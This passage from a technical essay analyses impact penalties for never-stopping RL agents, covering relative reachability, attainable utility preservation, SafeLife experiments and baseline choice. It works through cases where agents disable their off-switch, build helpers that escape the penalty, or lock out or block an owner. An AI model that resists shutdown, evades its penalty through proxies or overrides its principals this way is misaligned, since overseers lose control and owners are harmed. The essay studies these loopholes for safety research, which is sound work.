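One-off harm also adds nothing to the long-run average. Suppose a robot floods a building, which we score as a distance of 1,000 per step, and dries it out after 10,000 steps. The total distance is 10 million, so the average over T steps is 10 million divided by T, which goes to zero as T grows. The same is true of a longer or worse flood, as long as it ends. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) criticizes the average criterion for ignoring everything a system does before it settles down. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy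 Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) describes the same property more neutrally, saying that the average depends only on steady behavior, whereas discounting makes the starting conditions matter.

If causing the flood let the robot earn 0.0001 more reward at every step from then on, the average reward would rise by 0.0001 and the average impact would stay at zero. With λ = 1, the robot would therefore choose the flood, even though the gain would take 100 billion steps to make up for the damage. An agent with γ = 0.9 and the same λ would compare a gain of 0.001 with a penalty of almost 10,000 and would not cause the flood.

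Averaging also gives the robot no reason to hurry, because the average reward and average impact are the same whether it mops today or in a thousand years. If the designer discounts the reward and averages only the impact, the robot again keeps putting off the mopping.

Theorists have finer criteria for breaking such ties. One is the bias, which adds up how far each step's reward differs from the long-run average. Among policies with the best average, those with the highest bias collect the most reward along the way. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a family of criteria, each more selective than the last, which ends with Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some critical value, and in a finite problem such a policy always exists. For the muddy floor with λ = 0.05, the critical value is 0.95, and the Blackwell-optimal robot mops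 at once.

But Blackwell optimality compares bias only between policies with the same average. Flooding the building gives the robot a strictly better average, so Blackwell optimality selects the flood too. Preventing this would require a limit on temporary impact or an ordinary discount factor.

### One run and many runs

When the environment involves chance, the designer usually averages over possible runs as well as over time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) explains when these two averages can differ. A reward process is ergodic if its average along one endless run equals its average across very many runs at a given step.

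Their opening example is also a delivery robot, which earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500, and it earns nothing more once it is destroyed.

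A long-run average does account for this kind of risk. If each trip along the short route had a 1% chance of breaking the vase, the vase would eventually break in practically every run. The average impact would be 1 in each of those runs and across all of them, so a λ above 0.2 would still make the robot take the long route.

A risk that the robot takes only once is different. Suppose the robot can try a new route on its first day. There is a 1% chance that the vase breaks for good. Otherwise, the robot finds a way to earn 1 per step without any damage. The expected long-run average of d is 0.01, but the average in a single run is 0 with probability 99% and 1 with probability 1%. A robot that muddies the floor at random on one step in a hundred and always mops straight afterwards has an average of 0.01 in every run. The expected average is therefore the same for occasional mud that is always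 cleaned up and a 1% chance of permanent damage.

Baumann and colleagues give a condition that separates these cases. The averages agree in the long run if, wherever the robot starts, it ends up moving among the same group of states and doesn't visit them in a fixed cycle. After trying the new route once, the robot stays for good in one of two groups of states, one with the vase whole and one with it broken, so this example doesn't meet the condition.

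With λ = 0.25, the gamble earns an expected 0.9975 per step against 0.8 for the long route, so the robot takes the gamble. It would choose the long route only if λ were above 20. This may be acceptable to a company with a thousand buildings, which can expect to lose about ten vases. But the owner of a single building either keeps the vase or loses it, so an expected impact of 0.01 is of little use to them.

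Switching from discounting to average reward doesn't remove the difficulty, since the standard method still takes an expectation over runs. Baumann and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a game in which each coin toss raises the player's stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, but the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5%, and almost every player who stakes everything eventually loses nearly all of it. Baumann and colleagues also review methods that train agents to do well along a single run.

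These methods don't carry over directly to impact. If damage grew and shrank by the same rule as the stake, it would shrink to almost nothing in nearly every run and become enormous in a few. An agent trained on the typical run would ignore the rare disasters that a safety penalty is mainly meant to prevent. For impact, it seems better to keep the expectation and also look at how the damage is spread across runs.

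### Planets and other remote effects

So far the distance d has been a small, sensibly chosen number. Over unlimited time, effects that nobody minds can dominate a carelessly chosen distance. One example, which Naiff and Goel credit to a 2021 post by Stuart Armstrong, is an AI that slowly shifts the planets' orbits.

If d is mass times displacement, people count for very little. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and all living people together about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms. Moving the Earth by one metre therefore counts for about as much as carrying every human being a hundred times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An agent that minimized this d would accept everyone's death if that helped it balance the planet.

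The problem gets worse when an effect grows over time. Suppose the agent's action causes a drift that adds ε to the distance at every step. The accumulated penalty for the drift is λε/(1 − γ)², compared with λ/(1 − γ) for a broken vase. The drift therefore incurs a larger penalty than the vase once ε exceeds 1 − γ, which is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 but only a millionth when γ = 0.999999. Under the long-run average, any steady drift has an infinite penalty, so the agent can't rank two actions that both cause one.

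Ordinary discount factors hide the problem. If a step is one day and γ is 0.99, anything a billion years away has practically no weight. But the agent then has little reason to care about damage that begins a few years from now. Raising γ enough to make it care about that damage also gives more weight to remote drifts.

Better features solve part of this problem. One step is to limit how much each feature can contribute. *Focused Skill Discovery* divides the weight on each variable by the largest change that variable can undergo, so each contributes between 0 and λ. Scaling the orbit this way keeps the average finite. However, every variable then has the same maximum, so a completely displaced planet counts as much as a completely destroyed city unless the designer adds weights that reflect what people care about.

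The coarse readings that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed also filter out changes too small to move any reading from one range of values to the next, and chaotic effects that the AI can't predict. In their example, an AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election. The AI could not have foreseen this, so it should not count as high impact.

The orbit example gets past both filters. The AI can estimate the drift, by assumption, and a drift that continues long enough will cross the boundary of any range. If the designer includes the planets' positions among the readings, an early nudge will eventually change those readings.

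The penalty's effect depends heavily on how the readings are combined. One formula that Naiff and Goel give takes the largest deviation in any feature. Once a scaled orbit reading has reached its maximum of 1, the agent could destroy everything else without raising the penalty. If the designer adds the deviations instead, changing the orbit adds a few points to the penalty, while the death of humanity adds as many points as there are readings that depend on living people. With enough readings like the stock exchange's closing figures, the death of humanity gets the larger penalty. The sum's safety therefore depends on the list containing far more readings about human affairs than about astronomy.

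The designer could also drop the planets from the list. This is a judgment about what matters to people, and Naiff and Goel conclude that any measure of impact needs some judgments of this kind. They think it may need fewer than a full account of human values would, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large event. When people disagree about the size of an impact, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest score. Under this cautious rule, the planets would count again if even one person cared about them.

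The choice of features doesn't change how the penalty adds up over time. If the features include the vase, breaking it forever still adds a total discounted penalty of λ/(1 − γ), and a flood that ends still adds nothing to the long-run average penalty. Features also describe where things are, which is only loosely related to why a change is bad. After a small shift in the Earth's orbit, people could still do nearly everything they could do before, whereas a broken vase can never hold flowers again.

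## Penalising the loss of reachable states and attainable goals

A deviation measure can compare what is possible after an action with what would otherwise have been possible, rather than comparing where things are. Such measures suit an agent that never stops because they need no final state. They depend on what the agent can still do from the present state over an unlimited future.

### Reachable states

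Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γᵣ belongs to this calculation and can differ from the one in the task. If the agent needs ten steps and γᵣ is 0.9, the reachability is about 0.35. If it can never get there, the reachability is 0. With γᵣ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever arriving, however long the trip takes.

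The simplest measure built on this is unreachability, 1 − R(current state; baseline state). A broken vase scores 1, the distance used in the earlier calculations. A change that takes k steps to undo scores 1 − γᵣᵏ.

| Steps needed to undo the change | γᵣ = 0.9 | γᵣ = 0.99 | γᵣ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
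| No number is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor therefore sets how long a repair may take before the change counts as permanent. With γᵣ = 0.9, a mess that takes 100 steps to clear up incurs about the same penalty as a broken vase, and with γᵣ = 0.9999 it incurs about a hundredth of that penalty.

A serious flaw of the unreachability penalty is that any permanent change scores the maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulated room where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but wedges it in a corner, while pushing it to the right leaves it movable. Even the push to the right cannot be undone exactly, because after moving the box back the agent stands on its other side. Both pushes therefore scored 1, and the agent took the quick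 path under every baseline they tried.

Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. A state adds to the measure only if it is harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it scores higher than pushing the box to the right. In the same test, the agent took the longer, safer path.

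Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases and four states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the states, the one with both vases whole and the one with only the other vase broken. The measure is 2/4 = 0.5 without discounting. With γᵣ = 0.9 it is 0.475, because one of the lost states was already a step away.

If the state records only which vases are whole, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so breaking k vases scores 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the eleventh about 0.0005. An agent that has already done a lot of damage therefore has little reason to stop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This could correct the problem but would make the measure depend on human judgments again.

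### Attainable goals

Relative reachability treats every state as a possible goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced these goals with a set of arbitrary reward functions, called auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted return that the agent would collect under that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty of attainable utility preservation (AUP) is

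Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

with the sum over all auxiliary goals. The agent never actually pursues these goals. It only pays, in proportion to λ, for actions that change how well it could.

The penalty uses many goals because the designer may have got the task reward wrong. An agent that can still pursue a wide range of goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one after somebody corrects it, even if that goal isn't on the list.

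In the vase example, suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the vase whole. If the robot takes a no-op and keeps the vase whole from then on, the return for this goal is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the robot takes the short route, the return is 1, from the present step alone. The penalty is 10 − 1 = 9, which reduces the robot's reward by 9λ. The formula uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the robot receives no penalty at later steps.

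The single charge of 9λ has the same discounted value as a charge of λ at every step starting one step later, since 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. The value function already includes the whole future loss, and no refunds follow, unlike with the distance-impact penalty. With γ = 0.99, the charge is 99λ.

As γ approaches 1, the robot's gain from the short route and its penalty grow almost in proportion. The gain is 0.2/(1 − γ) and the penalty is λγ/(1 − γ), so the robot spares the vase if λ exceeds 0.2/γ. This threshold is about 0.222 at γ = 0.9 and 0.202 at γ = 0.99.

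The units of an auxiliary goal are arbitrary, and doubling its rewards would double the charge. Turner and colleagues therefore divided the penalty by the total value of the no-op, Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op). This changes the vase example a great deal. The charge becomes 9λ/10 at γ = 0.9 and 99λ/100 at γ = 0.99, so it can never exceed λ, while the robot's gain rises from 2 to 20. (Once the vase is broken, the no-op value is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero, which is why the definition requires a positive divisor.)

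The table compares these penalties and also gives the one-off gain from delivering an urgent parcel, which the robot can do only by breaking the vase. Relative reachability here uses the same stepwise inaction baseline as AUP and is computed over the two states of the vase.

| Penalty | γ | Charge for breaking the vase | Smallest λ that blocks a gain of 0.2 per step | Smallest λ that blocks a one-off gain of 1 |
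|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0.9 | 0.5λ | 4 | 2 |
| Relative reachability | 0.99 | 0.5λ | 40 | 2 |
| AUP | 0.9 | 9λ | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| AUP | 0.99 | 99λ | 0.202 | 0.0101 |
| AUP divided by the no-op value | 0.9 | 0.9λ | 2.22 | 1.11 |
| AUP divided by the no-op value | 0.99 | 0.99λ | 20.2 | 1.01 |

Plain AUP behaves like the accumulated penalty. The other two penalties are bounded, so they can deter the agent from pursuing one-off gains but not recurring ones. Plain AUP therefore seems better for the vase, and a bounded penalty for a worn track in the gravel.

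### When the agent could undo everything

An agent that runs for a long time needs a discount factor close to 1, which changes the relative size of AUP's penalties for different effects. Suppose the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with a clean hall floor, and mopping takes one step. With γ = 0.9, a clean floor has a value of 10 and a muddy floor has a value of 9, because the robot could mop at once and lose only one reward. The penalty for muddying the floor is therefore 0.9λ. With γ = 0.99 it is 0.99λ, while the penalty for breaking a vase is 99λ.

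If the agent can undo a change, that change can lower its best return for a goal by only a limited amount. Suppose the goal gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and let V(x) be the best expected return from state x. If the agent can get from x to y in N steps on average, it can go to y first and pursue the goal from there. It misses an average of at most N in reward on the way, so V(x) is at most N below V(y). If the agent can reach every state from every other, the average number of steps from y to x likewise limits how far V(y) can be below V(x).

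As γ approaches 1, the values grow roughly as 1/(1 − γ), while the differences between them stay below a fixed number of steps' worth of reward. Multiplying every value by 1 − γ turns it into a kind of average reward per step and shrinks the differences to zero in the limit. If the agent can get from any state to any other, every state then has the same normalized value, so a penalty on normalized values vanishes. Dividing by the no-op value has the same effect if the goal yields some reward in the long run. Under this version, the penalty for the muddy floor is 0.09λ at γ = 0.9, about 0.01λ at γ = 0.99 and about 0.001λ at γ = 0.999.

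As γ approaches 1, the penalty counts only losses that the agent can't reverse. For example, a broken vase has a normalised value of 0 and a whole one has a value of 1, whatever γ is. Krakovna and colleagues proved the matching result for reachability, that R approaches the probability of ever reaching the state as γᵣ approaches 1. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) likewise note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that AUP penalises actions only lightly if the agent can easily reverse them.

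The environments that Wan and colleagues chose for learning without resets have this property, apart from some transient states. So the condition that makes it safe to learn in one unbroken run also removes the normalized penalty for a very patient agent. That is reasonable if nothing is lost for good, but less so if "reversible" means that the robot could put a whole town's furniture back in 50,000 steps.

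AUP also never requires the robot to put anything back. The robot incurs a penalty of 0.9λ for muddying the floor, because it could mop, and no further penalty if the mud stays there forever. Under an accumulated penalty with γ = 0.9, however, any λ above 0.1 makes it mop at once. A penalty on abilities therefore does not discourage an agent from leaving easily repaired harm in place.

The limit γᵣ = 1 has the opposite problem in the real world, where hardly anything returns to exactly the state it was in. With an exact description of the state, walking across a carpet would make almost every earlier state unreachable. For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues propose giving the agent credit for reaching states similar to the target, with the credit decreasing exponentially with a distance between states. The designer must then decide which states are similar, and this choice largely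 determines what counts as reversible.

### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in 2019 in five small grid worlds, each with one characteristic mistake the agent could make. It could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back on, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. In every world except the one with the vase, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and the researchers' hidden score subtracted 2 for the mistake.

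The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. An agent with a perfect model, planning nine steps ahead, avoided all five mistakes. An ordinary learner without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the human and disabled the switch. An AUP agent that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test, and versions with other baselines failed one or two tests each.

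The random goals did not refer to crates or people, yet five of them were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the values of different goals rise and fall together. For example, a crate stuck in a corner lowers the value attainable under nearly any goal that depends on where crates are.

As the arithmetic suggests, the agent incurred heavy penalties merely for moving when the discount factor γ was low, because its auxiliary values depended on its immediate surroundings. In the crate world, performance was best at a γ of about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1. The researchers attribute the fall to the larger amount of experience needed to learn the auxiliary values, so it doesn't test the limit derived above.

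The tests also put an artificial upper limit on λ, because reaching the goal ended the episode. The agent could then pursue no auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing was λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. A continuing task has no final step, so this limit would not arise.

The 2020 experiments moved to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent sees a 25-by-25-cell window and can move and create or destroy adjacent cells. It earns reward for tasks such as growing gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cell patterns don't affect the reward and are easy to damage, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbed them.

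The researchers could not learn values for random goals over billions of states, so they used a single auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned to estimate the value of this goal. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

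| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Grow gray cells, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Grow gray cells, more green cells around | 63% | lower |
| Grow gray cells, with random yellow cells appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |

A cruder penalty for each cell that differed from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, but also to less reward. In both tasks, the world changed little by itself. Where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

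Turner and colleagues were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary goals didn't bring the improvement that more goals had brought in the grid worlds, and that AUP learned the easy task faster than PPO. They suggested that the penalty might work as a shaping reward. If it were a shaping reward in the strict sense of Ng and his co-workers, it would leave the optimal policy unchanged and give no lasting protection. The unscaled AUP penalty for the vase does change the optimal policy, so shaping can explain at most part of its effect.

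The design of these tests limits what we can learn from them about endless tasks. The SafeLife score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have existed if the world had evolved naturally for the same number of steps. AUP looks ahead without limit, but the researchers judged it by a final state. Neither set of experiments shows how an AUP agent performs over an unbroken run of millions of steps after training.

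### Gains as well as losses

Relative reachability penalises only lost abilities, whereas AUP penalises any change, including improvements. Turner and colleagues included improvements with the off-switch in mind. Suppose somebody will switch the delivery robot off at the next step unless the robot spends this step disabling the switch. Let the auxiliary goal give a reward of 1 per step while the robot is on. Doing nothing gives a value of 1, and disabling the switch gives 10. A one-sided penalty for this increase is zero, and the absolute penalty is 9λ.

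The robot also gains future deliveries worth 9 by disabling the switch. It therefore accepts being switched off only if λ is above 1, for any γ. A λ of 0.25 is enough to save the vase, but the robot would still disable its switch.

The problem gets worse when the robot has more notice of the switch-off. If the switch-off is two steps away, doing nothing now still leaves the robot able to disable the switch at the next step, so the two values barely differ. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. This is why the agent without a model failed the off-switch test. The planning agent compared the values after nine steps, by which time an agent that did nothing would have been off.

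In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues that used inaction since the start as the baseline, agents disabled the off-switch under the one-sided versions of relative reachability and AUP but not under the absolute versions. This pattern did not hold in another test, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

Penalising gains can discourage useful actions. If somebody else muddies the hall, mopping raises the robot's value under the clean-floor goal from 8.1 to 9, so the robot incurs a penalty of 0.9λ for cleaning up. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising differences can hinder desirable change more than penalising decreases does. A designer who wants a robot that both accepts being switched off and repairs things can't get both behaviours just by choosing between the two formulas.

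The absolute penalty is also meant to discourage an agent from gaining power. Money, spare parts or control over other machines would help an agent with almost any goal, so acquiring them raises most of its auxiliary values. But these values are bounded. If a goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, its value cannot exceed 10. An agent whose value is already 9.9 can be penalised by at most 0.1λ for a further gain, even if the gain lets it take over the building. Dividing the penalty by the no-op value weakens it further, because that value grows with the agent's power.

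### Helpers that escape the penalty

Stuart Armstrong raised another objection, about agents that can build other agents. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so if the agent builds a second machine to do the work, the measure may not include the second machine's abilities.

In the vase example, suppose the robot can spend one step building a helper that also delivers parcels, and that the robot's task reward counts parcels whoever carries them. The robot programs the helper to watch what the robot does next. If the robot takes the long route, the helper never breaks the vase. Otherwise, the helper takes the short route.

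Building the helper incurs no penalty. The robot could still protect the vase by taking the long route at the next step, so the auxiliary value is still 10. After that, the robot takes no-ops forever. The AUP penalty for a no-op is always zero, because the formula compares the no-op with itself. The helper breaks the vase and delivers one parcel per step. The robot's return is 0 for the building step and 9 afterwards, which is more than the 8 it would get from the long route, whatever the value of λ.

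Comparing values several no-ops later, as the planning agents did, detects this particular trick. The robot's own no-ops release the helper, so by then the vase is broken if the robot built the helper and whole if it didn't.

A penalty on gains is harder to defend. In one of Armstrong's examples, the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, and the agent starts eight steps away. With γ = 0.9, the auxiliary goal's starting value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Penalising increases above this value keeps the agent at least eight steps from the button and forces it to take a 28-step detour to its real goal. To avoid the detour, the agent builds a helper that walks to the real goal in nine steps, passing right beside the button. The helper could then press the button with a single step, but the measured value of the auxiliary goal hasn't changed because the agent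 is still eight steps away.

The agent has to give up some control for this to work. If it could order the helper to step on the button, that would count as one of its own abilities and raise its value. Armstrong also found that a helper doesn't defeat a penalty on losses when the baseline is inaction since the start. An agent that gave its only pair of legs to the helper could no longer reach the button, and it would be penalised for that loss. This suggests that relative reachability, which penalises only losses, is less vulnerable to helpers than AUP is.

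The obvious fix is to add the helper's abilities to the agent's, but the designer then has to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong compares a helper with a boulder that rolls past the button. The boulder can't turn aside because of its momentum, and the helper can't because of its program, so it is hard to say which of them "could" have pressed the button.

One reply is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalise only increases in its ability to do it. A helper that makes the agent much better at its task then raises the value that the penalty measures. In the delivery robot example, this change leaves the vase unprotected, because the robot can earn 10 from its deliveries whether the vase is whole or broken. The agent can also still avoid the penalty for building a helper. If the helper is programmed to hold the agent back for a step when the agent finishes building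 it on time, but not when the agent finishes a step late, then pausing and building have the same value at each step and building incurs no penalty.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, February 2026) gives the agent five separate goals, weighted so that the earlier ones dominate: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, a form of AUP, and the task. The AUP term compares the auxiliary rewards the agent expects after acting with those it expects after doing nothing, given that it can't see the whole state. The action that creates a new agent copies all five goals into it, so the original agent can't choose the goals of helpers it makes this way. It is less clear how the design handles a machine that the agent assembles from parts, or a boulder that it pushes.

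The guarantees also fall far short of covering an endless task. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability that an agent with learning errors breaks a rule within a fixed number of rounds. The theorem assumes that every safety margin exceeds a threshold. By the theorem's definitions, the smallest margin is at most α₄, the weight on the AUP term, and the threshold is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the current one. With such a γ, the bound grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so after a few rounds it is uninformative unless the errors are tiny.

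### Whose abilities count

A robot could lock the vase's owner out of the room and leave the vase on its shelf. Because the robot has the key, every auxiliary goal about the vase would keep its full value for the robot. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's own options. The paper's method first limits harm to the recipient, then chooses among the remaining actions according to the agent's task.

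Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on other agents instead. Their acting agent learns a task in a place that others will use after it has finished. When it reaches its last state s′, it receives an extra reward in proportion to F(s′), which the designer can define in three ways:

- the return that others can expect from s′, averaged over the designer's guesses about who they are and what they want
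- the return under the worst of these guesses
- the average again, but with each return capped at what it would have been from the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for harm and gains none for help

An experiment in a simulated kitchen compared the first version with a method modelled on later work by Krakovna and co-workers. That method considers only what the acting agent could do in future. The table gives the number of extra steps needed by the acting agent and then by the next one.

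| Task | No extra reward | Own future returns | Other agents' future returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The peanut task shows the difference most clearly. Cooking contaminates the kitchen, and the next agent has a peanut allergy. The acting agent has no allergy, so if it imagines itself as the next cook, it wipes the surfaces, which takes one step. This leaves the kitchen unusable for the other agent. Only an agent that considers the other's returns disinfects the kitchen, which takes two steps. In the salt task, the tall acting agent puts the salt on a high shelf if it plans for someone its own height.

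An agent can also give too much weight to others. In another experiment, an agent with a very high weight on a neighbor's garden took a penalty of 50 to build a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer path. In a workshop where agents made boxes, a high weight led the first agent to carry materials for the second, and the average reward of the two fell.

The extra reward arrives only in the final state, so an agent that never stops never receives it. An agent that can choose whether to stop may therefore continue forever to avoid a bad extra reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and prove that the agent will stop if every task reward is negative, there is no discounting and some policy reaches a final state. This result does not cover the delivery robot, which earns positive, discounted rewards and has no final state.

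A designer could move the idea into a continuing task by using the AUP comparison at every step and replacing the robot's value with the owner's. Suppose the owner gains 1 for each step that begins with the vase whole. If the robot breaks the vase, the owner's return falls from 10 to 1 and the robot's penalty is 9λ, as before. If it builds the helper instead, the vase survives one more step and the owner's return falls to 1.9, so the penalty for building is 8.1λ. Building the helper gained the robot 1 over the long route, so any λ above about 0.12 now makes building worse than taking the long route. The penalty applies even though the robot could have protected the vase, because the owner's return depends on what happens to the vase.

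However, to calculate the owner's return, the designer has to specify what the robot will do after the present step. This question doesn't arise in the kitchen, where the others start only when the acting agent has finished, but the delivery robot and the owner share the room permanently. The figures above are based on the assumptions that the robot takes no-ops from the next step on and that the designer knows what the owner wants. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about what the owner wants can lead the agent to do harm. Different people's returns may also be on very different scales, which makes adding them up a value judgment too.

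## Choosing the baseline for an agent that never stops

The designer of any impact penalty must choose a baseline, which describes what the world would have been like otherwise. The usual baselines agree at the first step and then diverge, so the choice between them matters more the longer the agent runs.

### A starting state that goes out of date

Suppose the delivery robot has an accumulated penalty with the starting state as its baseline, and the owner picks up the vase to give it to a friend. The vase was on its shelf in the starting state, so if the robot lets the owner leave, it is penalized λ at every step from then on. With no vase to avoid, it can take the short route and collect a net 1 − λ per step, for a return of (1 − λ)/(1 − γ). If it instead blocks the door, it misses one delivery and then goes back to the long route, for a return of 0.8γ/(1 − γ).

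If one blocked attempt makes the owner give up, the robot blocks the door whenever λ is above 1 − 0.8γ, which is 0.28 at γ = 0.9 and 0.208 at γ = 0.99. A weight of λ = 0.25, which earlier made the robot spare the vase, therefore also makes a robot with γ = 0.99 keep the vase against its owner's wishes.

This behavior is called interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines it. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy scores better than the default, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is removed and only the penalty or other extra reward is left. With the starting state as the baseline, a robot that blocks the door avoids the penalty of λ per step that a robot doing nothing receives once the vase is gone.

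Using the starting state as the baseline also penalizes the robot for ordinary change, such as the moving hands of a clock, an example from Turner and colleagues. The robot can't do much about most such changes, so they only add a constant to its penalty, but it can reverse some of them. If the owner buys a second vase in the third year, a deviation measure that counts vases will penalize the robot for as long as the vase is there, because the starting state doesn't contain it. The robot can end the penalty by getting rid of the vase. Once people have changed something permanently, the penalty for it is the same whatever the robot does, so it no longer constrains the robot.

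### The world in which the agent never acted

A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes its incentive to interfere with other people's actions, at least in deterministic environments. The baseline already includes whatever other people do, so an agent that does nothing receives a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna pointed out that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it did nothing becomes "more and more different" from the real one, until the comparison no longer seems relevant. Suppose that without the robot's deliveries the owner would have closed the shop in the second year and sold the vase. The baseline then has no vase, but the real shop still has one because the robot kept it supplied. The robot is therefore penalized λ per step while the vase is whole. It earns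 0.8 − λ per step if it keeps protecting the vase and 1 per step if it breaks it, so raising λ strengthens its incentive to break the vase.

Nobody can observe what the world would be like without the robot, so the robot has to simulate it, and no later observation corrects the errors. Krakovna also disliked that the baseline depends on how long the robot has been running. Two robots in identical rooms, one switched on yesterday and the other ten years ago, would have different baselines and might behave differently.

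People's reactions make the baseline even harder to define. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal that switches on their AI failed, its designers would probably try again, so the world without the AI would soon contain the same AI. They want the AI to leave such later attempts out of its calculation, which makes the baseline a world where the designers, oddly, don't try again.

Chaos widens the gap even when nobody reacts to the robot. Lindner and colleagues argue that in an environment sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leaves the world very different from how inaction would have left it, so the agent is penalized for almost everything it does. With a large λ, the agent does nothing. With a λ small enough to let it move, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage, because it is also large for harmless changes. They are less worried if only unusual actions, such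 as firing a weapon, have such large effects, since an agent can do most jobs without them. The problem arises when merely moving about has this effect, and it gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting details.

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single courses of events, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose one of the variables the penalty tracks is whether it rains in town on a certain day next year. The chance of rain is 30% with or without the robot, but any movement the robot makes redraws the outcome at random. Two separate courses of events then differ about the rain 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the robot is penalized for a difference it did not intend to cause. If the penalty compares the two probabilities, the difference is zero. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that did this.

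Comparing only average outcomes can hide an agent's interference, though. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues consider a visitor who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the visitor would break the vase, and should not break it in the other 90% of cases. A robot that kept every visitor out and smashed the vase itself 10% of the time would match the baseline average exactly and incur no penalty.

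They therefore want to compare the agent's world with a single alternative in which chance events turn out the same way. In a simulation, a designer can do this by fixing the random seed, the number a program uses to generate chance events. They don't know how to do it outside a simulation. A robot in a real building has to deal with both chaos, where comparing with a single alternative goes wrong, and cases like the visitor, where comparing with an average goes wrong.

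It is also not obvious that a penalty should ignore chaotic effects. Krakovna said on AXRP that if it does, an agent that can foresee such effects may deliberately use them, for instance by serving apricots to the voter in Armstrong and Levinstein's example to swing the election. Krakovna leaned towards discouraging these effects even when they are beneficial, because people could not follow the agent's reasons, but conceded that nobody has a good definition of them.

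### Paying the agent to undo its work

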